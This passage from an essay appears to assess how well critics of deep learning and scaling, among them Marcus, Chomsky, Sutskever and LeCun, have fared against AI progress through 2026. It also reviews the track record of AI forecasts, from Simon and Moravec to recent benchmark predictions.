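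These failures were real, and people who relied on the models needed to know about them, but they turned out to be poor evidence of lasting limits. Image generators could handle requests like the one about the cubes within about three years, and language models have gone far beyond arithmetic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system that can help find such a proof can perform logical inferences in some way,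 whatever one thinks about whether it understands them.

Progress in software and research has been almost as fast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), METR reported that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

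Marcus's criticism has held up better on reliability, which he has stressed since at least 2016. That year he said in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* that researchers were nowhere near a system that could summarise an article "in a way that you trust". Models now routinely summarise articles, but whether a reader should trust a summary still depends on the article and the stakes. METR's figures don't settle the question either, because a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length.

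Self-driving cars are a good test of his point about reliability. In 2022 Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, and he argued that networks would keep failing in situations unlike their training examples. He was right that such mistakes would continue. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Even so, Waymo's cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, which the same article cites.

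In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at the job within five years. Marcus was also right when he pointed out in 2022 that no radiologist had been replaced.

### Were the returns running out?

Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning in his January 2018 paper *Deep Learning* and wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall". In his *Nautilus* essay of March 2022, he suggested that scaling was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

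It isn't clear what would count against the second statement. In one sense the returns to scale had always been diminishing, as the curves of Kaplan's group showed, and nobody disputed that. Marcus must have meant the stronger claim that making models larger would no longer do much for the abilities he cared about. His evidence, drawn partly from DeepMind's report on Gopher, was that models larger than GPT-3 had improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures.

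Later that same month, Hoffmann's group used Chinchilla to show that DeepMind had made Gopher too large for the amount of text it learned from. Some of what looked like a limit of scaling was therefore the result of using compute poorly. Marcus could fairly answer that it took an idea to find this out. But he could not tell from his evidence whether scaling had reached a limit or the models had been trained badly. His claim also failed as a prediction about reasoning, which has since improved more than almost any other ability.

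Two of his other arguments from 2022 have held up better. He wrote that scaling laws are observations that may not hold forever, unlike the law of gravity, and that predicting the next word is not the same as comprehension. The loss figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 support the first point, since the loss hardly moved for almost three years and then fell quickly. But the figures could also have misled critics, since anyone who had seen them at the end of 2025 would have had good reason to think that the returns were over.

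Marcus wrote *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* just after the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2025. He recalled the idea that scaling up language models would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most useful work at least as well as people. "I said it would never work. It didn't," he wrote. His evidence was that leading researchers now agreed with him and that most companies were seeing little return on their spending.

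This is a different claim from the one he made in 2022. A method can keep improving for years without reaching AGI, so the results of 2026 refute the suggestion that returns were nearly exhausted but leave the claim about AGI open. Marcus also remembered being more definite than he was. He had written "perhaps" in the *Nautilus* essay, and in a passage from May 2022 that he quotes in the later essay, he allowed that scaling "may well be better than anything else we currently have".

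Kahn reports that in Lisbon Marcus also worried that billions of dollars and a great deal of talent were being wasted on pure deep learning when they could have gone into research on human thinking. This repeats the 1960s complaint about funding, and it is just as hard to judge. Neural networks have earned far more than a critic in 2022 would have expected, but nobody knows what a comparable investment in Marcus's preferred approach would have produced.

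### Chomsky and the impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky was harsher than Marcus. In a May 2022 email that Marcus published, Chomsky wrote of GPT-3 that "its only achievement is to use up a lot of California's energy". Taken literally, that was wrong, and Chomsky didn't maintain it. At the Lisbon conference six months later, he compared language models to snowploughs, which are useful for clearing streets but of no scientific interest.

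Chomsky's serious argument is that a theory of human language should explain why people have the languages they do and not others. For instance, no known language forms a question by reversing the order of all the words in a sentence, and Chomsky thinks children couldn't learn such a language in the normal way. He said that a language model would learn it just as well as English. He compared such a model to a theory in physics that allowed both everything that happens and everything that can't happen. In an interview the next year, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), he called the models "incapable in principle" of shedding light on how people acquire language. His lesser objection was that they need astronomical amounts of text, while children manage with very little.

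None of this is a prediction that networks will perform badly. Chomsky even granted that more data and another trillion weights would improve the imitation. Therefore, nothing a model can do for its users, even proving the Riemann hypothesis, counts against him.

One premise of the argument can be tested, though, and Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) describes how computational linguists have done so. They made impossible versions of English, for example by reversing whole sentences or by placing the negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even, and trained small networks on each version. Transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 model learned every impossible language less well than ordinary English. LSTMs, the older design, learned impossible languages about as well as ordinary English, as Chomsky had said.

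So the premise that networks learn both kinds equally well is false for at least some transformers. That doesn't make them a good theory of human language. A transformer can still learn much of a language that is harder for it, whereas Chomsky claims that children could hardly learn such a language at all, and the networks in these tests were tiny by current standards. But the result does mean that a network's design affects which languages it learns easily, so linguists could learn something from it after all.

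### Doubts inside the field

By 2025 many of the doubters were AI researchers themselves. In March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a study of where AI research was heading. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it and surveyed the wider community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the best-known result, that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey also found that 60 per cent expected human-like reasoning to need methods that were at least half symbolic.

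*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67 per cent of the 475 respondents were academics and only 19 per cent worked for companies. The people with the most experience of very large training runs were therefore a small minority. The question also had no deadline and no definition of a current approach. The first models trained to reason at length came out while the panel was working, and respondents could have counted them as current or not. It is even less clear how anyone would decide whether half of a system's methods are symbolic.

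In TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the AAAI study, says the huge investments in scaling had always seemed "misplaced" to him because there was no comparable effort to understand the systems. His objection doesn't depend on any forecast, and the successes of 2026 don't answer it, since a system can become more capable without anyone understanding it better.

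Ilya Sutskever's doubts attracted more attention, because he had helped build AlexNet and had been chief scientist of OpenAI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In his account, companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, so they had all started doing the same thing, and there were now more companies than ideas. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thought the fundamental problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

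A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The prediction about scaling has held up very well. The claim that something is missing is hard to test until somebody says what it is, and Sutskever declined to discuss his ideas in detail. His new company had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, so he also had a commercial interest in good ideas mattering more than the biggest computer.

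Sutskever cited in support AlexNet, which had needed two graphics processors, and the transformer paper, in which no experiment had used more than 64 processors. He estimated that those 64 processors, from 2017, were equal to about two of today's. Patel objected that people had adopted the transformer only after it kept working at larger and larger scales, and asked how a company with 50 ideas and less compute would recognise the next one. Sutskever agreed about the transformer but said that his company had enough compute to prove its ideas. They disagreed about how much compute it takes to recognise a good idea, but neither thought that ideas were unnecessary.

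Yann LeCun, who had trained networks to read handwritten digits in the 1980s, went further. Throughout 2025 he argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence through scaling, because a machine also has to learn how the physical world behaves. At the end of the year he left Meta to start a company based on that view. Sutskever mentioned one of LeCun's favourite comparisons, that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever said evolution and years of looking at things might explain much of that, but not why people also learn mathematics and programming so quickly, since those skills are too recent for evolution to have helped.

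| Who and when | Claim | Kind | What would count against it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 2006 | AI needs a few people with their own ideas, not more followers of fashion | Method | A major advance by followers of fashion | Fits 2012 well, later years less well |
| Scaruffi, 2012 | Brute force, with almost no new concepts in 20 years | Method | New concepts published in those years | Wrong, by his own list |
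| Marcus, 2012 | Deep learning has no obvious way to do logic and will struggle with abstract ideas | Task | Networks that reason well | Right for years, then overtaken |
| Marcus, January 2018 | Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Returns | Continued rapid progress | Wrong |
| Marcus, December 2018 | No obvious way to take in facts by reading | Task | A network that learns facts from plain text | Wrong by 2020 |
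| Marcus, 2022 | Scaling is perhaps near diminishing returns | Returns | Large gains in reasoning and truthfulness | Wrong on reasoning, partly right on reliability |
| Chomsky, 2022 | Language models explain nothing about human language | Method | No level of performance | Open, though one premise failed for small transformers |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | Scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | Task | AGI from current approaches | Open |
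| LeCun, 2025 | Scaled-up language models won't reach human level | Task | Human-level AI from a language model alone | Open |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Scaling will keep helping, but something important will be missing | Returns and task | A halt, or a system with nothing missing | Right that it keeps helping, otherwise open |
| Marcus, December 2025 | Scaling alone will never produce AGI | Task | AGI from scaling alone | Open |

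The critics did worst when they named something a network couldn't yet do or suggested that progress was about to slow. The claims that remain open are mostly about AGI, which has no agreed test.

### Are today's systems just bigger networks?

The critics can reply that the systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Their developers add reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the models reason at length, run programs and look things up. In mathematics they can use Lean, which is fully symbolic because it applies human-written rules to explicit formulas. Marcus made this kind of argument in 2022 about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, a symbolic technique from the 1950s.

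This reply is correct that the successes of 2026 can't show that size alone would have been enough. Nobody has yet spent the largest training budget of 2026 entirely on predicting text and then asked the resulting network to prove a major theorem in a single pass without tools.

They don't show that Marcus's alternative was right either. He wanted systems that start with some built-in knowledge of space, time and causality, and that reason about abstract knowledge by manipulating symbols. Lean does much less. It checks whether the model's steps are valid but doesn't choose which step to try, and finding the right steps was the hard part of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can also do the checking. When an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated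 reasoning...* (2026). In 2018 Marcus guessed that some parts of an intelligent system would correspond to symbolic operations and others wouldn't. That may well be true, but almost any successful system would fit such a broad description.

It is also hard to say where scaling ends and a new idea begins. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was both a new way to train language models and a new way to use enormous amounts of compute. Sutskever said, citing posts on Twitter, that companies were already using more compute for it than for pretraining. He found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether to call this scaling or just a better use of resources. If scaling means enlarging the network and its training text, the critics are right that something else was necessary. But most of the additions count as scaling if the term means finding general methods that improve with more compute,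 as Sutton recommended.

If, as the reply holds, networks succeeded in the 2020s because researchers added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and proof checkers, then the researchers had good new ideas. That is consistent with Marcus's complaint that deep learning needed to be combined with other things, but it contradicts Scaruffi and anyone else who said that connectionists had nothing but bigger computers.

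### What advocates of scaling claimed

Marcus says that "scale is all you need" was popular enough to appear on a T-shirt, and he names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a major proponent. Prominent researchers who held the view literally are much harder to find.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is one of the fullest statements of the case for scale. Gwern described the hypothesis as the radical theory that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale that was then out of reach. Under this hypothesis, such networks would become ever more intelligent as computers improved, and a simple network that was big enough would develop properties that researchers thought would need complicated designs.

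That is close to a claim that size is enough, but the definition also includes learning algorithms and diverse experience. Gwern also called GPT-3's design obsolete and flawed in major ways, and expected better designs to do more with the same compute. The essay describes models like GPT-3 as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI. LeCun had compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning without labels is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Gwern thought that GPT-3 had finally made the cake rise, and that large models would become components of other systems.

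Most of the essay's predictions have been correct. It predicted that much larger models would be worth building, and they were. Its worst mistake was to say that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, which underestimated the position it defended.

Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind, put it more bluntly in May 2022, when he wrote on Twitter that it was "all about scale now" and that the game was over. But he went on to list what remained to be done, and several items were research problems. The list included better memory, more efficient computation, other kinds of input and innovative data.

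Hinton has made some of the boldest statements. He once joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. Marcus quotes him as saying in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". But in the same interview, Hinton said this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs as well as a massive increase in scale, and gave the transformer as an example of such a breakthrough.

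Others made narrower claims. Sejnowski (2020) argued in *Unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* that practical language programs became possible once models approached the complexity of the real world. This implies that size is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. One would expect this view from a builder of NETtalk, whose computers had limited him to small networks. Kaplan's group claimed only that loss would keep falling along a curve. Andrew Ng, who had helped lead the project that recognised cats, suggested in 2016 that AI could soon do any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. That was a bold claim, but it excluded every task that requires a person to stop and think.

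## What the record of predictions shows about forecasting AI

Selective quotation can make either critics or enthusiasts look foolish. Scoring a whole collection of forecasts by one rule is fairer, but only a few people have done this for AI. They found that the early forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed were far too optimistic, while forecasters in 2024 and 2025 mostly underestimated progress.

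### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. The two then compared that year with the year of the prediction.

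The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first, that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, was wrong. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy the researchers could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of it. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, had more support, since 34 of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

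They also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts, but they had misread a spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they took to mark experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. An expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation instead, 54 per cent of people working specifically on AGI chose dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. This may be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

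The 15 forecasts that had failed by 2012 show that some people were much too optimistic, but not how many of the other 80 were wrong, or in which direction. Armstrong and Sotala took the failures as a warning about the rest, because the two groups were similar. But every forecast that had come due by then was bound to have failed, since nobody had built human-level AI. A forecast for 2030 couldn't fail yet, however badly its author had reasoned.

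Armstrong and Sotala's best point is that experts judge well when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicted in 1965 that AI would arrive by 1990 had to wait 25 years to find out. They also distinguished "grind", steady work that money can buy, from "insight", a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, as the long decline in the cost of computing shows. Insight is much harder to forecast, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could predict when it would be solved.

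Forecasting AI from hardware works only if the remaining problems can be solved by grind, without new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't argue that they could.

### Simon's dates and the words in *Life*

Symbolic AI researchers made some of the boldest wrong predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value (Open Philanthropy 2016). The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, according to Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial*.

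The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful, because he said how uncertain he was. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if anyone built such a machine within 100 years, which he considered more likely than not, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* He was wrong too, because his range was too narrow.

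In *Life*, Darrach (1970) had Minsky predicting "with quiet certitude" that a machine would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years and would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. This is the most quoted forecast of the period, but Minsky denied making it. Scaruffi's timeline presents the words as Minsky's and doesn't mention the denial. Grace noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's data listed a prediction by Darrach, a journalist, under "expert authority". Holding the words against Minsky isn't fair, and Simon's predictions are bad enough to support the case against symbolic AI's forecasters without them.

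### Eighteen months of expecting too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He began with an article he had published in March 2025. He then looked at forecasts from a panel he joined that August, in which AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) answered the same questions. He also considered surveys and statements by the heads of AI companies.

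| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd, 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd, 23%, well above average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters, 3 hours; Todd, 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
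| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters, 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters, $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

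AI progressed in mathematics much faster than most researchers expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. As Todd notes, AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. That was less than two years after the survey. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

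Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. When scores double at a steady rate, going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 per cent and expects two more points each time will predict 10 per cent after three further steps, but three more doublings would give 32.

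The misses are correlated, because when AI improves faster than expected, almost every benchmark forecast is too low. Five such misses are therefore weaker evidence than five on unrelated questions. Forecasters did better outside the benchmarks. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this date.

The verdict depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the most prominent public predictions, and by August only one of the five it had settled was correct. The failures included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People who make such predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, while a panel also includes people who expect less. Both records can be accurate, but either one alone would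 mislead a reader about forecasters in general.

One very aggressive forecast did well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace it described. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July. The scenario was too fast, but its error was smaller than that of many respectable forecasters who had expected too little progress. The hardest part of the scenario was still to come, and close observers still disagreed about it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026) in November, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI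 better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gave about 20 per cent.

### Moravec counts operations

Forecasters can use models as well as judgement. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, and Armstrong's summary lists among the lessons that models are better than expert judgement. The best-known model came from Hans Moravec, who wanted to know how much computing a brain does and when anyone could afford that much.

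In May 1976 Moravec was working on robot vision at Stanford, a center of symbolic AI, and he wanted bigger computers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he complained that his colleagues had stopped discussing how small their machines were, partly because they feared losing money. He also accused influential people in the field of "scientific snobbery", because they hoped to find laws of intelligence and looked down on problems of scale.

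Moravec estimated that human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image every second. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. A rough count of how often the brain's neurons can switch also gave a factor of about a million. He reckoned that a small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 cost $1,000, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected them to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors reached the mass market, and tenfold in the five after that, which would bring the cost of human equivalence down to $1 million by 1986.

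Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, wasn't persuaded. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy's view that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that current ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power, but he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

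McCarthy also proposed a test. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does with one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human vision on a single picture in that time.

This was a good reply to the claim that AI already had brute-force solutions to most of its problems, but it works less well against learning. Running the trained AlexNet on one photograph takes about 1.5 billion operations, or 25 minutes at a million operations a second, though its weights would not have fitted in a PDP-10's memory. Training it at that speed would have taken nearly 16,000 years, so nobody in 1976 could have found the weights needed to pass McCarthy's test this way.

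Moravec's forecast was badly wrong. By his later figures, a workstation in the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and ran about as fast as a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought around 100 of them, not the million he had forecast. He had expected prices to fall faster than they did, and he had probably also overestimated the power of the $1,000 computer he started from.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec repeated the exercise with better data. The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's job takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. From the price of computers since 1900, Moravec predicted that a $1,000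 machine would reach this speed in the 2020s.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing as the retina in the same volume, and that a program could be as efficient as hand-written vision code. Neither assumption is safe. In the mid-1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got a tenth of the later figure. But when computers double in speed for the same money every 12 to 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only three to five years, so even a crude estimate could be useful. The chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov doesn't test the estimate, though Moravec offered it as a check. Deep Blue had a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain, and Moravec simply assumed that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess.

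Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was very good. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for $1,599 that does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although a card isn't a complete computer and runs that fast only on suitable work. When Moravec redid his calculations in the mid-1980s, he moved his date from 1986 to about 2020 or 2030. It then stayed there, unlike a forecast that is always 20 years away.

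He wrongly thought that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap, and that AI would have to wait for affordable computers. Companies trained language models on very expensive computers because a single trained model can serve millions of users. He correctly predicted that manufacturers would train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones that ran them. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for the brain would take about ten weeks to train Chinchilla.

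Moravec also distinguished matching a brain's speed from matching its intelligence. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines running 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, long after he expected people to have such machines at home. Gwern judged in 2020 that Moravec's forecasts were holding up, and the successes of 2026 strengthen that judgement. Moravec was also partly right about the order in which computers would master skills. He expected theorem proving to come early and hand-eye coordination to be among the last, and AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while robots still folded laundry more slowly than people.

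### Why sensible people missed deep learning

Moravec also noticed that the power available to an individual AI program stayed near a million instructions a second between 1960 and 1990, while computing in general became about 100,000 times as powerful. As machines became cheaper, more researchers got one, but none got a much faster one. So for 30 years hardly anybody in AI, symbolic or connectionist, could see what a large increase in computing power would do.

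Gwern bases an explanation on this kind of shortage in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. While computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers can get better results by building in knowledge of the problem. A general learning method has to learn that knowledge from examples, so it does worse in early comparisons. Funding and researchers then go elsewhere, its results get even worse, and its failures accumulate. Nobody can show that it would do better than its rivals on a larger machine, because no larger machine can be spared for the test.

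Meanwhile, hardware keeps getting cheaper, until a researcher with almost no funding can afford the failed runs needed to find what works. Gwern stresses that a supercomputer of the 1980s or 1990s could have run an impressive demonstration if someone had known exactly what to run, but finding that out would have taken many failed runs on the same machine. Once a single graphics processor was enough, the results seemed to come without warning.

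AlexNet fits this account very well. But Gwern goes too far in claiming that discovering backpropagation earlier, even in the 1950s, would have made little difference. A 1960s computer could have trained NETtalk in days, and Widrow and the SRI engineers abandoned neural networks because they had no method for training hidden layers. A working method would have given them a reason to continue, even though they still couldn't have built AlexNet.

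A more serious problem is that the explanation doesn't help forecasters tell good methods from bad ones. It implies that a good general method will lose early comparisons, run out of money and look refuted, but so will a bad one. The supporters of any failed approach can say that their method is good and only needs a bigger computer. That claim is a prediction only if some result at some scale would count against it.

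The explanation can be tested by comparing how quickly methods improve. A general method that will overtake a specialised one should improve faster as compute and data increase, even while it is still behind. Researchers can look for this in fairly small experiments, and the method's supporters can predict the scale at which it should be ahead. Transformers passed such a test against LSTMs, but perceptrons with fixed random detectors would have failed it. Gwern's 2020 essay on scaling made a prediction of this kind by extending GPT-3's curves, and suggested that models would solve many language benchmarks by the time they had ten trillion parameters. Much smaller models did well on many of them within a few years.

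### Large bets that disappointed

Three large projects of the 1980s fell far short of their goals despite plenty of backing, whereas the usual story of neural networks is about sceptics who refused to back something that worked.

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers. These would use many processors to run programs that answer questions by logical deduction from stored facts and rules. The engineers built the parallel machines, but the machines were not intelligent. Most Western evaluations call the project a failure or at least a poor investment, according to Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. But Roland and Shiman say it contributed substantially to Japan's computing infrastructure.

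American officials used fear of the Japanese project to get money from Congress for the Strategic Computing programme. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on it. DARPA planned to build much faster computers to run expert systems, which are programs that apply rules based on what human experts know. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The programme promised 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second.

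The faster computers arrived, but the expert systems didn't grow to match. MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years, and faster processors don't help people write rules. Rules also interacted with one another and worked poorly on raw images and sound. The vision system in the programme's experimental self-driving vehicle had trouble with shadows, dirt on the road and low autumn sunlight.

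Strategic Computing did not produce the promised machine intelligence, but it did a lot for parallel computing and speech recognition. Its logistics planner, DART, reportedly saved more money in the first Gulf War than the whole programme had cost.

Cyc relied on knowledge more than on hardware. Douglas Lenat started the project in Texas in 1984 to write down the common sense that books leave out, such as that a person who dies stays dead. He hoped that once Cyc contained enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, roughly 100 times as many, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. It had found some commercial uses, but not the success Lenat had hoped for.

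Critics accused connectionists of expecting size to make up for missing ideas, but the charge fits symbolic projects such as expert systems and Cyc at least as well. People had to do more work as those systems grew. A neural network can learn from more text without anyone writing more rules, so it benefits far more from a bigger computer. A sponsor could have noticed this difference in the 1980s without knowing which approach would win.

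### The cases that drop out of the story

Neural networks occupy only one of four boxes.

| | Later worked | Fell far short |
|---|---|---|
| Critics or sponsors dismissed it | Networks with learned hidden layers | Large perceptrons with fixed random detectors, and many ideas that nobody remembers |
| Sponsors backed it | Chess by searching through moves, parallel computing | Cyc, the Fifth Generation, general-purpose expert systems |

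Historians write about neglected ideas that succeeded and about expensive failures. They seldom write about neglected ideas that deserved their neglect, because these leave few records. To estimate how often dismissed ideas turn out well, a forecaster also needs to count the ones that didn't, and most of those are missing from the histories.

As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 research approaches all need more computing power, and that 100 of them would eventually succeed if they got it. Early results are poor for 80 of these 100 and for 810 of the other 900. If critics dismiss every approach with poor early results, they dismiss 890, of which 80, or 9 per cent, would have succeeded. The chance was 10 per cent before anyone saw the early results, so a forecaster learns very little from the dismissal. A history that included only those 80 would make it seem that critics are always wrong.

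Suppose someone measures how each dismissed approach improves with more compute, and 60 per cent of those that would succeed improve steadily, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Steady improvement then appears in 48 good approaches and 81 bad ones, so an approach that shows it has a 37 per cent chance of success, up from 9 per cent. If the test is so lax that half of the bad approaches also pass, the chance is only 11 per cent. Steady improvement is therefore good evidence only if bad approaches rarely show it. An advocate who tries 20 tasks and reports only the one that kept improving has provided hardly any evidence that the approach will succeed.

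### What a forecaster could have measured

Gwern asked of the years before deep learning, "what graph should I have believed". The answer depends on the date.

In 1965 the clearest trend was the falling price of components. Moravec puts the price of a transistor at $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, published his forecast that chips would keep getting denser for another decade. A forecaster could have predicted much cheaper computing with some confidence. But results on neural networks were discouraging. Stafford's second trained layer had barely helped, and Rosenblatt's Mark I had stuck at about 85 per cent on two typefaces. Someone who relied on these results would have bet against a bigger perceptron and been right. Nobody knew how to train hidden layers well, so there was no trend for networks that had them.

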